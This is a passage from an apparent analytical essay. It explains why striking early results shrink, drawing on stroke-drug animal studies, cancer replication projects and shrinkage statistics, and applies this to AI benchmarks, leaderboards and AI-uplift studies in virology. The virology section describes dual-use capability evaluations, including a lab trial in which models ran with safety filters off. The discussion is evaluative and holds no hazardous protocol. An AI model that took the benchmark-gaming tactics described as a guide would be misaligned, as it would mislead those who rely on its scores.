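| Random assignment | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Treatment group concealed from the researchers | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Animals with high blood pressure | 17.6% | 47.8% |

This could happen without any dishonesty. The surgeon blocks the artery by hand and may be a little gentler with a rat they know is about to get the drug. Someone filling the treatment group first may take the animals that are easiest to catch, which could be the weakest or the calmest. In a survey of stroke researchers that Macleod and colleagues cite, some who said they had randomized meant only that the animals were "chosen at random from the cage".

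The same few studies tended to be careful in several ways, so the rows of the table overlap and their differences can't be added together. Studies that hid each animal's treatment group from the person measuring the damage found about the same effect as studies that didn't. Macleod and colleagues still think the most plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that poor methods inflated the results, and they advise future researchers to plan for true effects of 10 to 20%.

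Unpublished experiments are another source of exaggeration. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement of Efficacy* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) examined 525 reports on 16 stroke treatments. Only ten of them (2%) reported no significant effect on infarct size, a share that would be very unlikely if researchers had published every experiment.

Sena and colleagues estimated what was missing by plotting each experiment's effect against its precision. Imprecise experiments should scatter widely, but to both sides of the average. If many of them show huge effects and few show tiny or negative ones, the missing results probably went unpublished. The trim-and-fill method adds mirror images of the lopsided results and recalculates the average. It added 214 experiments to the 1,359 in the data, and the average effect fell from 31.3% to 23.8%. This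 is only an estimate, since things other than unpublished experiments can make such a plot lopsided.

The method found nothing to correct for NXY-059 itself, though it had only nine publications to analyze. For *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke* (2009), Bath, Gray and colleagues looked for missing results more directly, by asking AstraZeneca and the original researchers for their data. They obtained four unpublished studies, two of which showed no effect, according to Sena and colleagues. With all 585 animals in the analysis, the drug still reduced brain damage and movement problems.

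So bias perhaps doubled the apparent effect, but it probably didn't account for all of it, because the randomized studies still found a 20% reduction. Most of that reduction must have failed to carry over from animals to patients.

Tests of AI systems can have the same flaws. An evaluation is unblinded if the developer's staff know which model wrote the answers they are grading, and a developer that publishes only its successful runs creates publication bias.

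### How the animals differed from the patients

The typical patient in the SAINT trials was 71 years old. Three quarters had a history of high blood pressure, more than a fifth had diabetes, and a fifth had already had a stroke. The typical animal was young, male and healthy apart from the stroke that researchers had induced. Only 7% of the animals had high blood pressure, and the drug did much less for these, as the table above shows.

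Patients also got the drug later than the animals did. Some experimenters gave NXY-059 five minutes after blocking the artery, and the median delay across the animal studies was 145 minutes. In SAINT II the mean was 228 minutes, because people have to notice the stroke, reach a hospital and have a brain scan. Bath and colleagues found that the drug protected animals when given up to three hours after the blockage, but only about a fifth of the patients in the two trials started treatment that early. But delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Diener and colleagues found no sign that patients who started within four hours did better than those who started later.

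Most animal studies measured infarct size, often by staining slices of brain, while the trials measured whether people could walk, dress and look after themselves three months later. Nobody knows how well infarct size in a rat predicts disability in a person, whose brain is hundreds of times larger. However, Macleod and colleagues point out that other stroke drugs had on average improved animals' behavior about as much as they had shrunk infarcts, so the choice of measure may matter less than the choice of species.

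We can set aside the explanation that patients got too little of the drug. Diener and colleagues report that 96% of the treated patients whose blood was tested had drug concentrations well above those that had protected animals. The blood tests don't show whether enough of the drug reached the right part of the brain.

It's also possible that NXY-059 does not protect human brain cells. Antonic, Dottori and colleagues (2018), in *NXY-059, a Failed Stroke Neuroprotectant*, grew human neurons in a dish, starved them of oxygen and glucose or exposed them to damaging chemicals, and added the drug at concentrations spanning a thousandfold range. The drug had no effect, while a mixture of other antioxidants protected the cells well. This experiment would have cost very little compared with a trial of 3,306 patients, but the case for running it first is easier to see in hindsight. Testing neurons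 in a dish also can't show whether a drug helps by acting on the blood vessels.

All of these explanations may be partly right. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, a review from October 2026, concludes only that this molecule did not work in these patients at this dose and delay. SAINT II doesn't show that free radicals are harmless in stroke.

### Two treatments that did carry over

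Removing the clot has worked far better than protecting the cells around it. In 1995 a trial run by the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke gave 624 patients alteplase or placebo within three hours of a stroke. Those on alteplase were at least 30% more likely to have little or no disability after three months. Patients with large clots benefit even more from thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a device through the arteries and pulls the clot out. Goyal, Menon and colleagues pooled five trials in 2016 and found that 46% of patients who had the procedure were living independently after 90 days, compared with 27% of those who did not.

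Alteplase, which succeeded in patients, had less impressive animal results than NXY-059. In Sena and colleagues' data, where it is listed as tPA, it shrank infarcts by 22.5% on average, about half the figure for NXY-059. But the evidence came from 105 sources and 4,029 animals, and correcting for missing experiments lowered the estimate only to 19.9%. A modest effect found by many laboratories was a better sign than a large one found by a few. I would not put much weight on the number of experiments alone, because many were done after alteplase had already succeeded in people. Cooling the brain also has a long and impressive animal record, but it has not become a standard treatment for stroke.

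Alteplase and thrombectomy did have a first step that doctors could check in patients, because a scan shows whether the blocked artery has opened. Alteplase had already passed that check in the heart, where doctors had used it since the 1980s. With NXY-059, doctors could measure how much of the drug was in the blood, but not whether it was trapping free radicals in the brain. According to a critique that Macleod and colleagues cite, researchers had not demonstrated this even in animals.

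A drug can dissolve clots and still fail stroke patients. In the 1990s, investigators stopped several stroke trials of streptokinase, which dissolves clots, because too many patients were bleeding or dying. Early results can also be too pessimistic. Three trials of thrombectomy, the physical removal of a clot, found no benefit in 2013, but they mostly used older devices and often didn't first confirm that the patient had a large clot to remove. Within two years, better devices and better patient selection had made the procedure effective. Forecasters could make a similar mistake if they treat a failed AI test as evidence of a permanent limit.

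### Running animal experiments like clinical trials

In 2019 the same US institute set up the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) to fix some of these problems. Six laboratories test the same treatments under a common protocol, while a separate center randomly assigns the animals to treatments and hides the assignments from the researchers. *Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke* describes the first round, which began with six promising treatments in young mice, then moved to old mice, and then to mice with conditions such as obesity and high blood pressure. After each stage the network dropped treatments that looked futile.

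The study included 1,772 mice and 670 rats, according to *A robust and reproducible automated MRI pipeline for quantifying tissue outcomes*. That is roughly as many animals per treatment as in the published infarct studies of NXY-059, so the study's main improvement over them was greater rigor.

Only uric acid, another antioxidant, passed all four stages. It improved the main outcome, a test of which way an animal turns when it walks into a corner, but Medical Xpress' *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023) reports that it showed no benefit on the secondary measures. SAINT I had also found a benefit only on the main outcome. The SPAN investigators asked for more animal studies before any new trial in stroke patients.

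Uric acid already has a mixed record in people. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trial that found no overall benefit in patients who also received alteplase, although a later analysis of 45 patients who had undergone thrombectomy seemed encouraging. *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* warns that no subsequent stroke trial has confirmed a positive result from this kind of subgroup analysis.

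Nobody yet knows whether SPAN predicts human results better than ordinary animal studies. One success in patients would be some evidence that it does, but testing this properly would require human trials of several treatments, including some that SPAN rejected.

### How often animal results carry over

Stroke is an unusually bad case of animal results failing in patients. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) tracked treatments for 54 diseases from their first animal study. The table covers the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old.

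| Disease group | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached an RCT | Won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

More than half of the treatments were for circulatory diseases, which lowered the overall approval rate. Among the rest, about 10% won approval. None of the three smaller groups had more than three approvals, so their figures could easily have come out differently. Treatments that advanced took a median of 5 years from the first animal study to any human study, 7 years to an RCT and 10 years to approval.

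The same analysis reports 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people. For each treatment with at least five animal studies, Ineichen and colleagues calculated the ratio between the share of its animal studies that were positive and the share of its clinical studies that were positive. If the two shares were 70% and 60%, the ratio would be 86%. This figure is compatible with a 5% approval rate because it does not mean that 86% of the treatments that work in animals also work in people.

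The comparison also leaves out treatments that nobody tried in patients, and its standard for a positive human result is far lower than a regulator's. It counts pilot studies, case series and good results on secondary outcomes. By that standard, SAINT I was a success. A treatment can have several such results and still fail the large trial that determines whether doctors will use it.

Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, found that published success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the definitions used. The rate also depends on which animal studies are sampled. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* cites a study of 76 treatments from highly cited animal papers in leading journals, which are not a representative sample of animal research. Human randomized trials had confirmed 37% of the treatments and contradicted 18%, and the rest were untested.

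*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, September 2026) gives a stricter count. It reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal damage, in rodents and rabbits. One study in five led to a human trial. Of 83 drugs that reached human trials and had a traceable outcome, regulators approved three (3.6%) as new drugs for the injury treated in the animals.

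Entwistle and colleagues call 3.6% the true success rate for new treatments from animal research, but they counted only drugs that had already reached human trials, so the rate from the first animal study onward must be lower. But their definition of success is narrow. Another 29 of the 83 drugs had approval for some other condition, and only 15 had definitively failed. The rest included drugs still under study and supplements that no company was likely to submit for approval.

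### Why a better test beats more candidates

Drug companies can now make and screen compounds far faster than in 1950, yet the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. To explain this, Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that how well tests predict results in patients matters much more than how many candidates are tested, and that gains in speed could not make up for even a modest loss of predictive validity.

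A simplified version of their model shows why. Give every candidate a true value, meaning how much it would help patients, and a test score. Measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate, and assume that both follow a bell curve. Let ρ be the correlation between them. A candidate that scores x on the test then has an expected true value of ρ × x. If a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score,

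expected true value of the winner = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

The highest score rises slowly as N grows. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.51 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.85.

| Candidates tested | Expected highest score | Expected true value if ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
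| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 |

A company that tests 100 candidates with the better test does better, on average, than one that tests 10,000 with the worse test (1.25 against 1.16). The second company would have to test about 40,000 candidates to match the first.

The table also shows how large the winner's curse can be. With 10,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, the winning score is 3.85 but the expected true value is 1.16, so 70% of the apparent advantage is not real. Testing more candidates raises the winner's expected true value slightly but raises its score much more. The same applies when an AI developer tries thousands of combinations of prompts and tools and reports the best benchmark score.

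The model depends on ρ, which nobody knows for most animal tests. Estimating it takes many drugs with results in both animals and people, and companies rarely run human trials of drugs that did badly in animals. The model also assumes a bell curve for convenience. A test might separate good drugs from terrible ones but be useless for choosing among the top few, and then the formula would be too optimistic about the top-scoring drug.

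Scannell and Bosley also suggest why validity might have declined. When a test predicts well, researchers find good drugs and have less reason to keep looking. The diseases that still lack a treatment are therefore disproportionately those with poor tests. Stroke fits this pattern, since more than a thousand candidate drugs have led to little success.

### Starting from evidence in people

Drug developers can raise predictive validity by starting with human genetics. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes a particular protein less active. If they get a disease less often than others, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent or treat it. This evidence comes from humans and often concerns the disease itself rather than a surrogate. Chance largely decides which variants a child inherits from its parents, so comparing people with and without the variant is somewhat like running a randomized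 trial.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as programs without it. The advantage was larger where researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene, as we would expect if the genetics were informative. Most supported programs still fail. If 5% of unsupported programs succeeded, for example, 13% of supported ones would. A genetic variant acts from before birth, whereas a patient may start a drug after decades of disease. Many conditions also have no useful variant to study.

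In 2011, AstraZeneca, which had paid for the SAINT trials, changed how it chose drugs after reviewing its own failures. The review, by Cook and colleagues (2014), found that 73% of projects with some human genetic link between target and disease were still active or had succeeded in phase 2, compared with 43% of the others. The company began asking teams for stronger evidence that they had the right target, that the drug reached the right tissue and acted there, and that they knew which patients would benefit. It also asked them to check safety and commercial prospects. AstraZeneca would have had difficulty showing that NXY-059 met the tissue requirement.

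Morgan and colleagues reported in 2018 that the share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that made it from selection through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and its mix of diseases and projects changed over the same years, so the new rules may not explain the whole increase.

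## Repeating landmark cancer experiments: why first effects shrink

NXY-059 moved from tests in rats to trials in people, so the change of species could explain much of its failure. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated famous laboratory experiments as closely as it could, in the same kinds of cells and mice, and still found far smaller effects.

### Choosing the experiments

The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, and Science Exchange, a network of laboratories for hire, ran the project from 2013 to 2020. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain that they ranked papers from 2010 to 2012 by citations and readership and took the highest-ranked. This gave them 53 papers, almost all from the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science* families of journals, from which they picked 193 experiments that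 supported the papers' main conclusions.

The team finished 50 of the 193 experiments, from 23 papers. The papers did not describe any of the 193 in enough detail for another laboratory to design a repeat, so the team had to ask the original authors. They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never replied. The team could not get any of the original data for 68% of experiments. Once work began, two thirds of experiments needed changes to their expert-approved plans, for example because tumors did not grow as the paper had described. On average, it took almost four years to go from selecting a paper to publishing the result of repeating its experiments.

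Reviewers at the journal *eLife* approved the plan for each experiment before it began, and the journal asked them to ignore whether the repeat "succeeded" when they later judged the write-up. *eLife* published 17 of the 18 full replication reports it received, and the team posted the other one online. The original results had reached the project because they were striking, but this process kept anyone from filtering the repeats in the same way.

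### How much the effects shrank

In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) measured effect size as the difference between treated and untreated groups, in standard deviations. For the 97 positive effects that they could compare this way, the median was 2.96 in the original experiments and 0.43 in the repeats, a drop of 85%. If tumor sizes follow a bell curve, an effect of 2.96 means that a random treated mouse has a smaller tumor than a random untreated one 98% of the time. With an effect of 0.43, that happens 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

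The repeat gave a smaller effect in 94 of the 97 cases. Had the original estimates been accurate, about half should have gone up.

It is harder to say whether the experiments "replicated", as Nosek and Errington (2017) had warned in *Making sense of replications*. About 79% of the positive effects pointed in the same direction the second time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 43% were statistically significant in the same direction, compared with the 87% the team expected if the original results were right. Only 18% of the original effect sizes fell inside the repeat's confidence interval. Forecasters usually need to know the size of an effect, so the 85% drop in effect size is more useful to them than any of these pass rates.

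Experiments with larger original effects still tended to have larger effects when repeated (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a reader who assumed every effect was exaggerated could have used the original results to guess which effects were strongest.

Original findings of no effect held up better than positive findings, but when Errington and colleagues pooled the original and repeat data for 15 of them, five became statistically significant. They point out that a small study finding no sign of toxicity can give false confidence that a drug is safe. Likewise, a small AI test that finds no dangerous capability can give false confidence that the model lacks one.

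### What the original authors objected to

Several of the original researchers thought the repeats were at fault. The cancer biologist Erkki Ruoslahti had reported that a peptide called iRGD helps chemotherapy drugs get into tumors, but the project could not confirm this. "They didn't do any troubleshooting," Ruoslahti told Science News in January 2017. Tim Errington, who led the project's research, replied that such troubleshooting amounts to fishing for a particular result.

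Atul Butte objected to the statistics used in the repeat of his team's experiment, which had found that an ulcer drug shrank lung tumors in mice. The repeat got very similar measurements, but the replicators corrected for having made several comparisons, and after that they could no longer rule out chance. When they combined the two experiments, the effect was significant again. Butte has a good case that "failed to replicate" was a misleading label for this result.

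Others pointed to differences in the experiments. In *Study finds reproducibility issues in high-impact cancer papers* (The Scientist, 2021), Miguel Del Pozo said that the mice's tumors reached the size limit after 45 days in the repeat, compared with 70 in the original. The replicators agreed that this prevented a clear comparison. Dean Tang called the repeat of a cancer stem cell study "highly flawed" because it changed methods and materials. Errington acknowledged that cost and time had forced some changes, but said the teams had documented them.

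Reviewers raised some objections only after seeing the results. When they assessed the plan for one experiment on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, they raised no concern about using some cell lines that differed from the original ones. After the effect failed to appear, they suggested that the different cell lines might explain why. They may be right, but someone would have to test that.

Unskilled laboratory work would also make effects shrink. If a technique takes years to learn, a hired laboratory may carry it out badly and get a weak result from a real effect. Errington and colleagues found no consistent link between successful replication and either the type of laboratory or whether the original authors had shared materials, though with 50 experiments they could easily have missed one. In a similar dispute in psychology, replicators revised their protocols with help from experts and original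 authors, and the results did not improve. Poor technique seems unlikely to explain most of an 85% drop. Even if it did, an effect that appears only in its discoverer's laboratory is not much use to a company that wants to make a drug.

The original methods probably contributed too. None of the 15 original animal experiments reported hiding the treatment groups from the researchers, and only one reported assigning animals at random. The NXY-059 studies with these flaws also found larger effects than those without them. So the 85% shrinkage combines bias in the original experiments with the effect of selection, and the project can't separate the two.

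### The same pattern in patients

Clinical trials are larger and stricter than laboratory experiments, but their striking results also tend to shrink. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 studies, each cited more than 1,000 times, that claimed a treatment worked. Later research of similar or better quality contradicted seven of them. For another seven, it found that the benefit was at most half as large, short-lived, or limited to fewer patients. It confirmed 20, and the other 11 had gone largely unchallenged.

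The refuted trials were smaller than the others, as one would expect if luck had inflated their results. But five of the six nonrandomized studies were also contradicted or weakened, some of them very large. One followed 48,470 women and suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected the heart, but later randomized trials found an increased risk of heart disease. Luck can't explain an error in a study of that size, so the women who chose hormones must have differed from those who did not.

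Very large effects shrink the most reliably. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira and colleagues, 2012) searched the Cochrane Database, a collection of systematic reviews of medical trials, for first trials in which a treatment changed the odds of an outcome at least fivefold. About one comparison in ten had such a trial. When later trials on the same question were added, 90% of these effects became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. If 10% of untreated patients recover, an odds ratio of 11.88 implies that 57% of treated patients recover, and one of 4.20 implies that 32% do.

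An odds ratio of 4.20 is still a big effect, so it would have been wrong to dismiss these treatments. But the typical first trial behind such a result had recorded only 18 events, such as recoveries or deaths, and a few more or fewer would have greatly changed the result. Very large effects were about three times as common for laboratory measures as for other outcomes, and were rare for deaths. The only treatment in the database with a large, well-supported survival benefit was a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing.

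More recent evidence is more encouraging. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) repeated Ioannidis's analysis on 89 newer studies with more than 2,000 citations each. Later research had adequately followed up only 24 of the 89. Of those, 20 held up, and the original effects were on average only 3% larger than the later ones (confidence interval from 12% smaller to 21% larger). Public registration of trials, which makes it harder to hide failures or switch outcomes, may have helped. However, the 24 studies with adequate follow-up may be unusual.

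### Why results that pass a filter are too large

Selecting for significant results can inflate effects even when every experiment is honestly run and unbiased. Suppose a drug truly lowers blood pressure by 4 points, and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 5. A trial that measured exactly 4 points would count as a failure, because a result is significant only if the reduction is at least about 10 points, or 1.96 standard errors. Any trial that finds a significant benefit therefore overstates it by a factor of at least about 2.5.

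*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that when estimates are unbiased and have bell-shaped errors, those that pass a significance cutoff overstate the true effect on average. The overstatement grows when the true effect is smaller, the measurement is noisier or the cutoff is stricter. If a journal or conference accepts only more impressive results, it will publish fewer false ones, but it will also exaggerate true effects more.

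van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated how much this matters in medicine, using 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane database. They could not see the true effects, but the spread of the results shows how large those effects must typically be. If treatments did nothing, the ratio of estimate to standard error would have a standard deviation of 1, and any extra spread must come from real effects.

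They found that the median trial had a 13% chance of reaching significance, given its treatment's true effect. Companies and doctors usually plan for an 80% or 90% chance, but they assume the benefit they hope for, and most treatments do less. When a trial with a 13% chance does reach significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. If a reader knows only that a result was barely significant, the typical exaggeration is a factor of 1.7.

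Trials that miss the significance cutoff can mislead in the other direction. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) concluded that nonsignificant results often correspond to important effects.

First effects can shrink even when no one hides a trial. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) finds signs of only a little publication bias in the Cochrane data. Hidden trials would add to the shrinkage, as they did in the animal studies of stroke drugs.

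The cancer experiments were much smaller than these trials, with a median sample of eight for the original positive effects. When eight mice or dishes are split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups must exceed about 1.7 standard deviations to be significant. The median effect in the repeats was 0.43 standard deviations. An experiment with four per group can detect a true effect of that size only if chance makes it look about four times as large.

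### How far to shrink a result

A forecaster can correct for this in advance. Treat the observed effect as the true effect plus an error, and suppose that both follow bell curves centered on zero. Then

expected true effect = observed effect × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

The fraction is Schultzberg's reliability ratio, applied here to any set of similar treatments or AI systems.

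Suppose an AI developer reports that a new training method raised a test score by 20 points. Suppose also that the true gains from such methods and the error in the test each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Both variances are 100, so the expected true gain is 20 × 100 ÷ 200 = 10 points.

The formula comes from comparing how likely each combination of true gain and error is. An observed gain of 20 could be a true gain of 20 with no error, no true gain with an error of 20, or 10 of each. True gains and errors each follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10, so the most likely combination has the smallest sum of squared distances from zero. Measured in standard deviations, that sum is 2² + 0² = 4 for the first two combinations and 1² + 1² = 2 for the even split, which is therefore the most likely. If the error had a smaller spread than the true gains, the best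 guess would be closer to 20. The formula gives the exact value for any pair of spreads.

The best guess of 10 points is still uncertain. The true gain has a standard deviation of 7 points around it, which leaves about an 8% chance that the method does not help at all. The estimate also depends on how much one believes similar methods typically gain. If that is 5 points instead of zero, the result should shrink toward 5, giving an estimate of 12.5.

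van Zwet, Schwab and Senn propose a version of this correction for medical trials, with a more flexible curve for the true effects. Under their estimates, a just-significant result should shrink by a little over a third. A later study, *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, compared single trials with all the trials on the same question, and confirmed that the significant ones were considerably too optimistic.

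Those medical figures do not apply to AI, because the size of the correction depends on the test. If a model gets about half of 1,000 questions right, its score has a standard error of 1.6 points. When models truly differ by about 10 points, the formula removes only about 2% of an observed gap, but if the leading models differ by about one point, it removes over 70%. A test with 20 long tasks, which is common when each task takes hours, has a standard error of 11 points. The formula then removes more than half of an observed gap, even among models that differ by 10 points.

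### Reporting the best of many attempts

The inflation gets worse if the developer ran the test several times and reported only the highest score. In the same example, with an error of 10 points, suppose each run is a fresh attempt by the same system.

| Runs | Expected best result if the true gain is zero | Expected true gain if the best result was 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
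| 10 | 15.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 1.3 |

With 20 runs, a method that has no effect will on average produce a best result of almost 19 points, so a reported gain of 20 is hardly evidence that the method works. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell which row applies. The developer could fix this by reporting the average of all the runs, which would also be more accurate than any single run.

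If the 20 attempts are instead 20 different systems, each with its own true gain, the winner is probably better than most of the others, and the shrinkage formula applies to it without further correction. A winning score of 20 still implies a true gain of about 10, provided the assumed spread of true gains is right.

Public leaderboards mix the two cases. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies could privately test several variants of a model and publish only the one that scored best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants instead of one raised the highest score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of votes against the other model. In the simulation, a company with weaker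 models could also overtake one with stronger models if it alone could test privately.

If half of the variance in the variants' scores came from luck in the votes, about 25 of those 50 points would disappear with new votes. The rest would persist because voters do prefer that variant. But they might prefer it for its length or friendly tone, in which case the score is a poor surrogate for usefulness.

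### Leaked questions and harder tests

Scores can also be too high because the test questions, or discussions of them, were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test questions. It will score 20% + (80% × 60%) = 68%. Unlike a score inflated by a lucky run, this one will still be 68% when the test is run again. A longer test won't help either if the same share of it has leaked.

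Testers usually check for memorization by rewriting the questions or writing new ones after the model's training data was collected. If the score falls, the model may have memorized the original questions, or the new ones may be harder. Testers can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both versions to people, or to an older model trained before the original test came out. If the new model's score falls from 68% to 55% and the older model's from 50% to 45%, harder questions probably account for about five points of the new model's 13-point drop. The other eight suggest that the original questions leaked into the new model's training data or happened to suit that model.

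Repeating a test in stages can help to separate these causes from a real drop in a harder setting.

| What the testers change | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but they run the test again | The first score was a lucky run |
| New questions of the same kind and difficulty | Questions had leaked or happened to suit the model |
| The setting, such as real work instead of a test | The model does worse in the new setting |

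The last case is the only one in which the model lost an ability it had shown. Better tools or a better model may restore that ability. If the first score came from luck or memorization, the model never had the ability.

Retesting the models that did badly also helps. If luck made the top model look good, it probably made some of the others look bad, and their scores should rise the second time. If the new test is harder, nearly all of the scores should fall. The cancer project could not make this comparison well, because it chose papers for their impact and only 15 of the original results with usable numbers showed no effect.

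### What one success still proves

Selection inflates estimates of how often something works, but a genuine success, even one that came after 49 failures, still sets a lower bound on what a system can do.

The success does have to be genuine. A model can guess the right answer out of four, and it can pass a coding test with work that the software's maintainers would reject. Someone may also have steered the model or given it part of the solution. A working break-in is much harder to produce by luck, so one break-in is stronger evidence than one correct exam answer.

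Predicting whether a success will repeat depends on knowing how many attempts were made. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, so its developer will very likely have a success to show on video. One success in 50 suggests a rate of about 2%, but rates from 0.1% to 10% are reasonably consistent with it.

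Whether a 2% success rate is high enough depends on the use. It would be useless to a doctor who needs one correct diagnosis for a patient. But an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, and can easily try again, has a 98% chance of succeeding within 200 independent attempts.

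## AI help with virology: from exam questions to the laboratory

Virology is one of the few dangerous subjects in which researchers have tested AI at several stages, from exam questions to a randomized trial in a laboratory. In 2025 the best model beat almost all the experts on the exam. In the laboratory trial that summer, novices using models of the same generation completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

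### The exam

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its 279 questions are about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties.

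Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, though they could not ask a colleague or a language model. They averaged about 22%, but this strict scoring understates how much they knew. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 75% of the time will get all five right only 24% of the time, and someone who guesses will do so 3% of the time.

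A high score therefore means a model gives good answers to clear questions from people who know which details to include. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives VCT results for a newer model, cautions that the test covers knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. For anyone worried about novices making viruses, the score is only a surrogate for what novices manage to do in a laboratory.

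### Novices taking the exam with AI

Zhang and colleagues moved one step closer to the laboratory by giving exam questions to novices who could use the models. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer coding tasks, and most did a single task, either with or without AI. Participants had 13 hours for the longest tasks. The AI users could consult several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

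The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The gain in accuracy itself was a little smaller, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which put them above the experts.

But the models usually scored higher on their own than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, novices using them scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. Most AI users said they tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Many of the novices probably couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so checking wouldn't have helped them.

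Novices with AI clearly beat the models alone on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. They scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early, so leaked answers may account for part of the gap.

AI also failed to help on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology planning exercise. The internet-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models affected this task. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that giving both groups the key scientific paper at the start made the task one of reading rather than searching. If they are right, much of AI's benefit comes from finding information, and that benefit will shrink wherever good information is already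 easy to find.

The study has limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, and all participants knew whether they had AI. More importantly, the outcome was a score on a computer-based test. A novice can raise that score by copying a model's answers, but can't keep cells alive that way.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of them work at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half were in biological fields, so the participants were not necessarily new to biology. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

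An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The internet-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and journals. They could read forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email, messaging and every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models before anyone knew who would be in which group.

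The five tasks together resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells through several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were accurate pipetting, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The team told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

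This was a much more careful experiment than most of the animal studies of NXY-059. The team registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and anyone who dropped out counted as a failure. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the team relaxed the standard for virus production because it had supplied too little material for the original one.

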